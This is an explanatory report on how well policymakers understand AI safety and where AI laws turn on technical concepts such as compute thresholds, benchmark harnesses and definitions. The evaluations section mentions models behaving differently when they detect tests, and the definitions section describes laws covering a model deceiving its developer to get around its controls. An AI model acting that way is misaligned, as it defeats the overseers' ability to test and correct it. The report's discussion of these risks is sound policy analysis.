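# Explaining AI safety to policymakers, and the evidence on technical literacy in government

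## What counts as technical literacy in a policymaker?

Technical literacy means understanding a technology well enough to ask useful questions about it and judge the answers, without needing to be able to build it. Policymakers are the people who shape public rules, including elected legislators, ministers, their staff, civil servants and regulators. Their technical literacy is now debated because governments have begun to write rules on AI safety, the study and prevention of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. Few of the people writing these rules have studied the technology.

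The difficulty is plainest in small legislatures. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) classifies 14 US states, including Montana, Wyoming and Maine, as having part-time legislatures with low pay and few staff. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), which uses figures from 2014 and 2015, puts a member's work there at 57% of a full-time job and pay at about $18,400 a year, with 160 staff for the whole legislature. Chang (2014), in *State legislator pay, by state*, gives 1.2 staff per member for legislatures of this type, compared with 8.9 for those closest to full time. The same aide deals with roads, schools, hospitals, constituents' letters and any bill that would require AI developers to submit to outside audits, on which the member has to vote.

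Such bills are now common. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted at least one by mid-year. The number of bills on AI in health care alone rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026). Members of Congress have more help than state legislators but face longer texts. One draft framework for the most capable models, released in June 2026, is almost 270 pages long. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

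Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, points out in TRT World's *US Congressman goes to school to study AI, returns worried and anxious* that members of Congress also vote regularly on complicated legal, financial and medical matters, and that the rules of Medicare are no simpler than computers. Members manage this without training as doctors or actuaries because they can draw on other people's knowledge, so how much they need to know themselves depends on what expertise they can get from others.

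### Literacy, expertise and capacity

Suppose a company's witness tells a committee that its new model passed every safety evaluation (a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves). A technically literate member can ask who ran the tests and what they might have missed, and can notice when the reply avoids the question. A member with technical expertise, meaning the knowledge of a practitioner or researcher in the field, could design a better test or build a model to try it on. Somebody must still check the witness's answer between the hearing and the vote, which takes institutional capacity, meaning the staff, time, money and access to specialists that let a legislature or agency get technical questions answered, both now and after the next election.

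Definitions of literacy vary mostly in how much they add to the technical core. Transformer describes it as knowing which questions to ask, which answers to distrust, and when a seemingly neutral claim reflects a political stance. *AI Literacy* (2026) also includes an understanding of how governments regulate AI and whose interests shape its development. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, separates technical literacy, a grasp of how data and algorithms work together, from "institutional literacy", which is knowing how to buy, contract for and audit technology. A procurement official may need institutional literacy more often. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) paraphrases as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy and scrutinise AI responsibly. That definition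 suits organisations that use AI better than it suits legislators, who may write rules for AI without deploying it. None of these definitions requires the ability to build a model, and *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026), which counts policymakers among those who need AI literacy, explicitly distinguishes it from expertise.

Members of Congress disagree about whether literacy requires using the technology. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. Senator Jim Banks said that experience helps when writing laws on AI. Representative Frank Pallone answered, through a spokesperson, that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. His comparison is more convincing for the decision to regulate than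 for the content of the rules, since drug laws rely on pharmacologists who know the doses and effects, and AI laws need comparable experts. What policymakers learn from using AI also depends on the tools they use. Senator Tim Kaine knows AI mainly as a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. His observation is fair, but it is a poor guide to frontier models, which are the most capable of their time.

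Technical expertise is rare among elected members. Representative Don Beyer enrolled for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies, and reporters still treat him as a curiosity. Shields and Eje (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures*, updated a database of state legislators with backgrounds in science, technology or health care and found very few who knew AI. They want more scientists to run for office and states to place technical knowledge in legislative staff and other offices. Hiring staff looks quicker, and it adds more knowledge of AI, because a chemist who wins a seat is still a layperson on the subject.

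Congress once had more capacity of this kind. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s, produced about 750 reports for committees in 23 years. A team in the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, took up part of the work in 2019 and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. On a smaller scale, Colorado's legislative staff sorted 247 bills from at least 41 states for their memo on health bills, sparing members the work. Capacity can replace a good deal of expertise, but it replaces literacy less well, because a member who does not know that a safety test can mislead has no reason to ask anyone to check it.

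### The technical ideas behind AI rules

A few ideas recur in almost every dispute over AI rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains them at length.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. Developers train an AI model on data instead. They set up a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of different strengths, and run a huge collection of text, images or sound through it. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has picked up patterns that nobody wrote down. Developers then refine it, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. A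 law therefore cannot order a company to delete the line of code that makes a model give dangerous advice, because there is no such line. The company can retrain the model or add a filter, and then test whether the advice has stopped.

A model's weights are the strengths of its connections, stored as a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. An inspector who had every weight would still not know why the model gave a certain answer. Interpretability research tries to find out by studying the model's internal workings, which Bengio and colleagues describe as still poorly understood.

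Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws use it to decide which models they cover. "Compute" can also mean the chips themselves or the speed at which they calculate, which is a rate rather than a total. Training compute is an incomplete measure of what a model can do, because much recent progress has come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them work longer on each question.

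Because nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, developers and governments rely on evaluations, which have known weaknesses. The test questions may have been in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Results from testing the model alone may not apply to the product, which adds web access, filters and other software. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". A clean result is useful, but it shows only that the testers found no problem under the conditions they tried.

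An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A person can catch a chatbot's error before acting on it, but an agent with the same flaw may place an order or alter a file before anyone checks. A rule that covers only the text AI systems produce therefore misses many of an agent's actions.

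### How knowledge enters policy

A policymaker may understand all of this and still vote the same way. In a 1979 paper, Carol Weiss, a scholar with long experience of research in the US government, asked what it means to "use" research (summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*). Later writers commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

Instrumental use means that knowledge changes a decision. In *Climbing the Ladder*, Landry and colleagues describe a strict version, in which knowledge of a single study leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Something close to this happened in 2025, when several AI companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards before release. Companies made those decisions, but Bengio and colleagues write that governments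 also rely partly on evaluations in decisions about releases.

Conceptual use of research changes how a person sees a problem, but it need not lead to a decision soon. Weiss argued in 1977 that officials turn to research more to orient themselves than to find solutions, and Carrie Conaway, who has worked between education research and policy, thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. The *International AI Safety Report* is designed for conceptual use. It makes no policy recommendations, but it presents policymakers with an "evidence dilemma": rules made early may be ineffective or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. A minister who had thought only about whether to regulate might begin to ask how much proof to require first, though the report's publication is not evidence that any minister has done so.

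Policymakers use evidence symbolically when they cite it to defend a decision they have already made. A possible case involves a survey of state AI bills that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, released in December 2026. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), the association presents the variety of state rules as a burden on companies and calls for a consistent national approach. The survey may be accurate and the proposal sensible, but the association speaks for firms that would bear the costs, so it probably held this view before the survey. A legislator who had already resolved to override state laws, and then quoted the survey in a speech, would be using it symbolically. A colleague whom the survey had persuaded might give the same speech, so counting citations is a bad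 way to measure influence.

### From explanation to better policy

The case for explaining AI to policymakers has five linked steps. An explanation here is any document, briefing, course or demonstration meant to help non-specialists understand a technical matter.

| Link | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Specialists find the material accurate, and it reaches the policymaker |
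| Attention | The policymaker or an aide opens the link, attends the session or asks a parliamentary question |
| Understanding | The policymaker can apply the idea to an unfamiliar case or spot a misleading claim, preferably some weeks later |
| Decision | A vote, amendment, budget or regulation differs from what it would have been without the explanation |
| Quality of policy | The rule achieves its stated aim at acceptable cost, and officials can apply it in practice |

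Attention is the easiest of these to observe, since email software can record who opened a link, but it doesn't establish the rest. An aide may open a briefing and misread it, and a member who understands it may still vote with the party. Older research on public services gives some idea of how often research fails to influence decisions. *Exploratory Research in Public Social Service Agencies* reports a 1983 finding by McNeece and colleagues that only 25% of the mental health directors who used research said it had influenced their decisions on programme changes. The figure can't be applied to AI legislation, but it is low even though it covers only directors who already used research.

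Losses also compound from one link to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 aides receive an accurate briefing and half of them pass each later link. Then 500 pay attention, 250 understand, 125 help change a decision, and about 62 of those changes improve policy. A study that measured only how many aides paid attention could not show whether the last number was 62 or zero.

A changed vote is not evidence of better understanding either. Colleagues with questions about AI seek out Obernolte, and one who simply takes his advice may change a vote without understanding the bill any better. A fluent but mistaken briefing can also change votes. Comparing people who attended an AI briefing with people who didn't can mislead too, because those who attended probably cared about AI beforehand, so their later votes might have differed anyway. Researchers address this with randomised experiments,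 in which chance decides who receives the briefing.

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, object to the picture of a single decision-maker who starts with a question, finds and weighs the research, and applies it. The five links are open to the same objection if they are read as a description of how laws come about. Knowledge also travels through staff, committees and rival lobbies, sometimes for years, and a change in how legislators think about an issue may never show in any one vote. The chain is more useful as a list of separate claims, each of which can fail while the others hold. An experiment that follows legislators for a few weeks can test whether they paid attention, and perhaps whether they understood, but it would probably miss a change of outlook that affects a bill three sessions later.

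## Where do AI rules turn on technical concepts?

A legislator can agree with the aim of a bill and still vote for a text that covers the wrong companies or requires the wrong evidence from them. The risk is greatest when a rule's scope depends on a technical term. The wording of the main AI safety laws shows where a misunderstanding would matter, though the laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have gone wrong in this way. The EU's AI Act has allowed fines for developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Similar laws in Illinois and New York take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

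### Compute thresholds

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangers and reporting serious incidents. Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

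California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That is ten times 10^25, a difference an aide could miss when skimming. California and Illinois also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer can estimate training compute with simple arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. For many large language models, the European Commission (2025) accepts this approximation:

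C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, which are mostly its weights. D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. (Technical papers often write N for parameters, but the Commission uses N for the number of chips.) The 6 reflects the work that each token requires. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

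6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is well above the EU's threshold, so its developer would have to notify the Commission. It is a little over a third of the way to the states' threshold, so none of the three states would treat it as a frontier model.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the model above. A developer has to reserve that much hardware in advance, so it knows early whether the law will apply. The Act gives this reason for early notification, in a passage that Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces. A developer can get a test score only later, once there is a model to test.

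Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples in private and keeps the best 10, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 included. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent", and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. A small model could therefore stay below the EU's threshold even if its parent was far above it. California's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later refinements of a model but mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation. The Commission also sets a 30% error margin for estimates, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10^25.

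Even an exact count of training compute can rank models in the wrong order of capability. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI computing, estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding. Pre-training, the initial training on a huge collection of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the refinement that follows. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, with $2 million spent on post-training in both cases, $20 million of pre-training matched what had previously taken $200 million.

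A compute threshold set between GPT-5 and its predecessor would have covered the predecessor, the weaker model, and exempted GPT-5. This is a problem for thresholds, but not a decisive one, because the exact totals are uncertain and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more compute again. The comparison also counts only the final training run. With the compute for experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more than its predecessor.

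That post-training takes little compute also matters for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use a small fraction of this amount to change the model's capabilities considerably without taking on any of the duties.

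How much these gaps matter depends on the threshold's legal effect. In the EU, exceeding it only creates a presumption. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters and the quality of the training data. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the California law however dangerous it is. California's legislators seem to have known this, since the law's opening findings say that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how dangerous they are.

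According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, which limited it to models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute. The price of computing changes, so two identical training runs could fall on different sides of that line in different years, even though the test looks like a sensible way to spare small firms. Legislators removed the cost test when they aligned the definition with California's.

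### Test scores

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering. Tests can capture this, which is one reason to write test scores into law instead. But the same model can get very different scores on the same test.

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had used two different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own model, which preserve its hidden reasoning from one request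 to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, the model scores 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the other. Effort does matter within the Standard harness, where the score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum with no further training, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

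Both scores are correct. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its maker's own tools. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives the 99.9% score. A legislator who heard that figure from OpenAI and 62.7% from a rival might think one of them was lying.

Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra would be covered under one harness and exempt under the other, and its developer would have every reason to submit the lower score. To prevent this, the law or the regulator would have to specify:

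- the version of the test and the set of problems
- the harness, and any tools the model may use
- the reasoning effort, or a limit on spending
- the number of attempts, and whether the best or the average counts
- who runs the test, and on which version of the model.

For a rule about dangerous capabilities, it is usually best to test a model with the strongest set-up a user could obtain, because a criminal would not choose a weaker one. A government comparing suppliers before buying a system has more reason to use the same harness for all of them. Legislators also need a test of the harm they want to prevent. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns unfamiliar games, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

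Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission judge a model's capabilities with "indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission accepts that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. The list of required disclosures doesn't mention the harness or the reasoning effort. A legislator who knew why GPT-6 Astra had two scores could have proposed a one-line amendment to add them.

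### Definitions

Even the number of AI bills depends on how an AI bill is defined. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, counted 1,804 AI bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with 240 in Congress and 1,564 in the states and Washington, D.C. New York had the most, with 176. The team searched for terms such as "facial recognition" and "large language model", then removed budget bills and bills that mentioned the terms only in passing. Some other trackers count every bill that contains the words "artificial intelligence". Transformer's figure of 1,346 state bills in part of 2026 suggests the pace has risen sharply, but it may use different criteria. The totals also overstate how much regulation is on the way, since roughly 30% of the bills in the ACLU sample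 focus on setting up task forces.

Pham and colleagues then looked for problems inside individual bills. A bill may define several dozen terms, many of which refer to one another, and few aides have time to trace every link. The researchers treat the definitions as a directed graph, in which each defined term is a point and an arrow runs from it to every other defined term used in its definition. A computer can then search for cycles, where the arrows lead back to the starting point.

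A cycle of definitions can make it hard to decide whom a law covers. Suppose a bill defines a "deployer" as a company that uses a high-risk system, a "high-risk system" as one that makes consequential decisions, and a "consequential decision" as one that affects a deployer's customers. To decide whether a company is a deployer, a court has to know whether its system is high-risk, which depends on whether the system's decisions are consequential, which depends on whether the company is a deployer. The company's lawyers could deny any one of the three and use that denial to support denying the other two.

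Pham and colleagues found a cycle of three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress. Not every cycle is a loophole, and some need only a small clarification, so a person still has to read the definitions the computer finds. The researchers also measure how heavily each term relies on others. They suggest that staff check the wording of "sensitive covered data" in the American Privacy Rights Act with particular care, for example, because it connects so many other terms.

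The method can find circular wording, but it can't show whether a definition fits the technology. In California's law, "large frontier developer" depends on "frontier developer", which depends on "frontier model", then "foundation model", then "artificial intelligence model", whose definition uses no other defined term. The chain isn't circular, but it includes the 10^26 threshold, and no diagram of the definitions would show that this threshold can exempt the stronger of two models.

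Some definitions make sense only to a reader who knows how developers test their models. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, when this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during evaluations that developers design to provoke it. Without this exception, the most thorough testers would have the most incidents to report, and a developer could improve its record by testing less. A legislator who didn't know about this kind of testing might take the exception for a favour to industry and try to delete it.

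Vague wording was one reason New York rewrote its RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with legislators, who replaced much of the text with language from California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her signature on the amended version to 27 March 2026, about nine months after the legislature passed the original. It isn't clear that anyone had misunderstood the technology, and the wish to match California may explain as much of the rewriting as the original's vagueness does.

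### Written instructions

Developers give many AI systems standing instructions in ordinary language, often called a system prompt, which apply to every conversation. For example, if the instructions tell the model to avoid content about real public figures, it should refuse to write a user's homework essay about Taylor Swift. Legislators can read these instructions without any training in computer science, which they can't do with a model's weights, and this makes the instructions tempting to regulate.

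*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examined two policies that treat the instructions given to AI systems as something governments can inspect or constrain: a US executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both assume to some degree that the text of an instruction is a good guide to what the system will do. To find out whether research supports this assumption, the study reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and classified their claims about what instructions can achieve as favourable or critical.

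The papers' findings conflict. Several found that explicit instructions make unsafe outputs less frequent, and that companies can adjust a system this way without retraining it. Others found that models remained unsafe for some uses despite clear safety instructions, or followed values built in during training more reliably than values a user had written. Small changes of wording, such as "must" for "should", can alter the result. A single reviewed study concluded that instruction writers are "essentially operating blind" because they cannot reliably predict the model's behaviour from the text, and Neumann and colleagues didn't test anyone's predictions themselves. But the conflicting claims are reason enough to doubt that reading the instructions can replace testing the system.

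Regulating a chatbot's instructions is also difficult in practice. The company that built the model, the company that turned it into a product and the user may each add instructions, often without seeing the others', and a company can rewrite its own overnight. Suppose a law requires a chatbot for teenagers to include an instruction never to encourage self-harm. An inspector could quickly confirm that the instruction is there, but the chatbot might still encourage self-harm in a long conversation. A better rule would require the company to disclose its instructions, report changes to them and test how the chatbot behaves, including in long conversations. The disclosed instructions would show what the company intended, and testers could compare the chatbot's behaviour with them.

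### Can legislators leave the detail to others?

Legislators could avoid many of these problems by setting only the aim in law, such as preventing AI systems from helping anyone build biological weapons, and letting regulators and standards bodies choose the tests and numbers. Legislatures already regulate medicines in much this way. This approach suits AI because a number can go out of date within a year or two, and a regulator can usually revise it faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

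The EU leaves much of the technical detail of its AI Act to the Commission. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, and Recital 111 describes the threshold as "initial". The detailed rules on synthetic data, distillation and error margins come from the Commission's guidelines, so members of the European Parliament didn't have to settle them.

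California has been more reluctant to give up control. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law California passed in 2025 lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions once a year, but the legislature has to enact them. Congress also does more of this work itself than legislatures in parliamentary systems, where, as Transformer points out, civil servants have a larger role in developing policy.

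The case for delegating numbers and methods is strong. A legislator who has never heard of distillation loses little if the Commission decides how to count it. The case is weaker for the choice of what to measure, because legislators often make that choice in their instructions to the regulator, sometimes without noticing. California's law directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. The last criterion favours compute over test scores, because nobody can test a model before it exists, but it is easy to read as ordinary good administration. A legislator who wanted the law to apply based on dangerous capabilities would need to notice this effect and argue for a different instruction.

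Somebody also has to check the regulator's work. The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute and relies on their "best judgement" for accuracy, so it depends on figures from the companies it supervises. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the Commission was wrong to leave out the parent model's compute, legislators would have to recognise the mistake themselves or wait for somebody to bring a case.

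Legislators who delegate therefore don't need the formula for training compute, but they need to know which danger a measure stands in for and how a company could satisfy it without reducing that danger. They also need some idea of what evidence would show that the measure has stopped working, and whether the regulator has the staff and access to collect it.

California's legislators will need this knowledge soon. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. If it proposes raising or lowering the 10^26 threshold, or adding a capability test, legislators will have to decide whether to agree, and the affected companies will probably offer them advice.

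## How much do policymakers know about AI?

Little is known about whether legislators have this kind of knowledge. No published study appears to have objectively tested what policymakers know about AI. Researchers and reporters have asked them to rate themselves or give opinions, and people who brief them have described what they didn't know. Most of this evidence suggests that many policymakers feel they know too little about AI, but it can't show how many actually do.

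### Self-ratings in the United States

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, reporters asked members of Congress to rate their understanding of AI from 1 to 10. In Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*, Senator Cynthia Lummis gave the lowest rating, 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace gave the highest, "eight or nine". Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, rated himself about 5 and said there was a lot he didn't know. Representative Don Bacon also chose 5, citing a couple of books he had read about AI.

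Lieu and Bacon probably didn't know the same amount. The question, as reported, didn't specify what a 5 meant, so Lieu may have compared himself with AI researchers and Bacon with other members of Congress. Learning about a subject can also lower a person's self-rating by showing them how much there is to know. Mace may have deserved her 8 or 9, but her rating isn't evidence either way. These members also weren't a representative sample of Congress, since they were the ones willing to discuss the matter on camera.

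*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials, drew names at random from its list of officials whose contact details are public. It collected 524 complete responses in April and May 2022 and another 504, from a separate sample, in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out about halfway between the two rounds.

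The officials rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across both years, 54% said they would not. The other 46% included officials who gave the neutral answer, so not all of them felt adequately informed. When asked about the next few years, 34% thought their local government was likely to face decisions about AI, while 57% thought it unlikely.

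Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly between the two surveys. It rose most among Republicans, a majority of whom supported regulation by 2023. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, security, democracy or anything else they asked about. This is a reason not to treat a shift in opinion about regulation as a sign of learning. The survey could have missed small changes, though, because each official saw only some of the questions about AI's effects, and the two samples contained different people.

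The 54% is also an unweighted share of those who replied. The researchers weighted the answers to match the wider population of local governments only in their statistical models. Their description of the sample gives the number of complete replies but not the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate the response rate from it. Officials who ignored a survey about AI may have known less than those who answered, or they may have been busier.

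An earlier CivicPulse survey shows another weakness of self-ratings. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) found that local officials who called themselves familiar with AI were more likely to approve of its use, including for facial recognition and military surveillance. In October 2020, 690 officials responded to the survey and 555 finished it. Knowledge may make officials more comfortable with AI, but officials who like AI may also read more about it, or their enthusiasm may make them overrate what they know. A self-rating can't separate these explanations.

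Self-ratings may not follow changes in knowledge over time either. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked US adults how much they felt they knew about AI, and 47% said a great deal or a good amount in April 2025, compared with 45% in March 2026. Americans may have learned nothing about AI in those eleven months, or they may have learned a fair amount while the subject grew faster than their knowledge of it.

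### Surveys outside the United States

British MPs were no more confident than American local officials. The polling company YouGov questioned 108 MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23%, or about 25 MPs, felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure for the House of Commons could easily have been seven or eight percentage points higher or lower. The July 2024 general election has since replaced many of the MPs.

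The question also did not cover the technology itself. An MP could understand what automated benefit decisions mean for claimants without knowing how a model learns, and one with an engineering degree could still feel unsure about AI's effects on society. YouGov also asked whether existing regulators had the skills to govern AI. Only 6% of MPs thought so, with almost no difference between the main parties (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*). The MPs may have been right, but judging regulators' skills requires some idea of which skills the job needs.

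More recent surveys that include Europe mostly collect opinions. Povaddo's *THE TIPPING POINT IS HERE* (2026) presents the views of 301 people who work on public policy in the United States and Europe. In the US group, 92% wanted stronger regulation of AI, compared with 70% in the European group, and 41% considered AI an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29%. These figures can't show which group knows more. Specialists disagree about existential risk, so neither answer can count as correct. Povaddo also combined lawmakers and their staff with advocates and analysts, some of whom may work on AI full time.

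Researchers have surveyed legislators about AI for other purposes too. *How new issues become polarized*, for example, uses replies from 129 US state legislators to study partisanship. The United Nations Development Programme's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence* describes the concerns that parliaments identify and the support they need. A parliament's list of needs is useful for planning a course, but it can leave out subjects that nobody there knows enough about to request.

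### Ohio and Washington in 2026

The most recent poll of a single legislature is the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll of 2 March 2026, a recurring anonymous survey of Ohio's General Assembly, which included six questions about AI. The General Assembly has 132 seats, and 40 members replied. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient. Thirty-eight percent were undecided on whether government should use AI more.

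The parties differed over who should regulate AI:

| Who should regulate AI? | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73% | 28% |
| States | 7% | 40% |
| Nobody | – | 8% |
| Undecided | 20% | 24% |

The percentages are less reliable than they look. They are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. If so, the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation was one person, and nine members across both parties were undecided.

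The poll is better evidence that Ohio's legislators use AI than that they misunderstand it. Axios describes the results as confusion and indecision, but whether Washington or the states should regulate an industry is a question about federalism, and a legislator could be undecided on it despite understanding AI perfectly. Legislators could also answer at once by following their party, without knowing anything about AI.

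Reporting from Congress addresses policymakers' knowledge more directly. Transformer says that politicians and their staff know less about AI than they need to, and that the staff responsible for AI are aware of this. Samuel Hammond, the think-tank economist whom aides consult, sees a shortage of technical talent throughout Congress, "but especially on the right". His organisation trains conservative staff in AI policy, so he is well placed to notice a shortage, but he also mostly meets people who want help, and his organisation benefits if others believe the shortage is serious.

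Advocates give the most specific accounts. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes the pseudonymous advocate Mass_Driver, who met with congressional offices in 2024 and 2025. At least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. One House member didn't know that large language models are not naturally readable by humans. A district office director asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is.

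The Representative's mistake matters more than the other gaps. Someone who thinks engineers can read a model's reasoning from its weights might support a law that requires companies to explain every output, and might then believe the companies' explanations. The whistleblower problem is a point of employment law, which a technically literate person could easily miss. The district director may have wanted the materials for constituents, many of whom might be asking about a data centre planned nearby.

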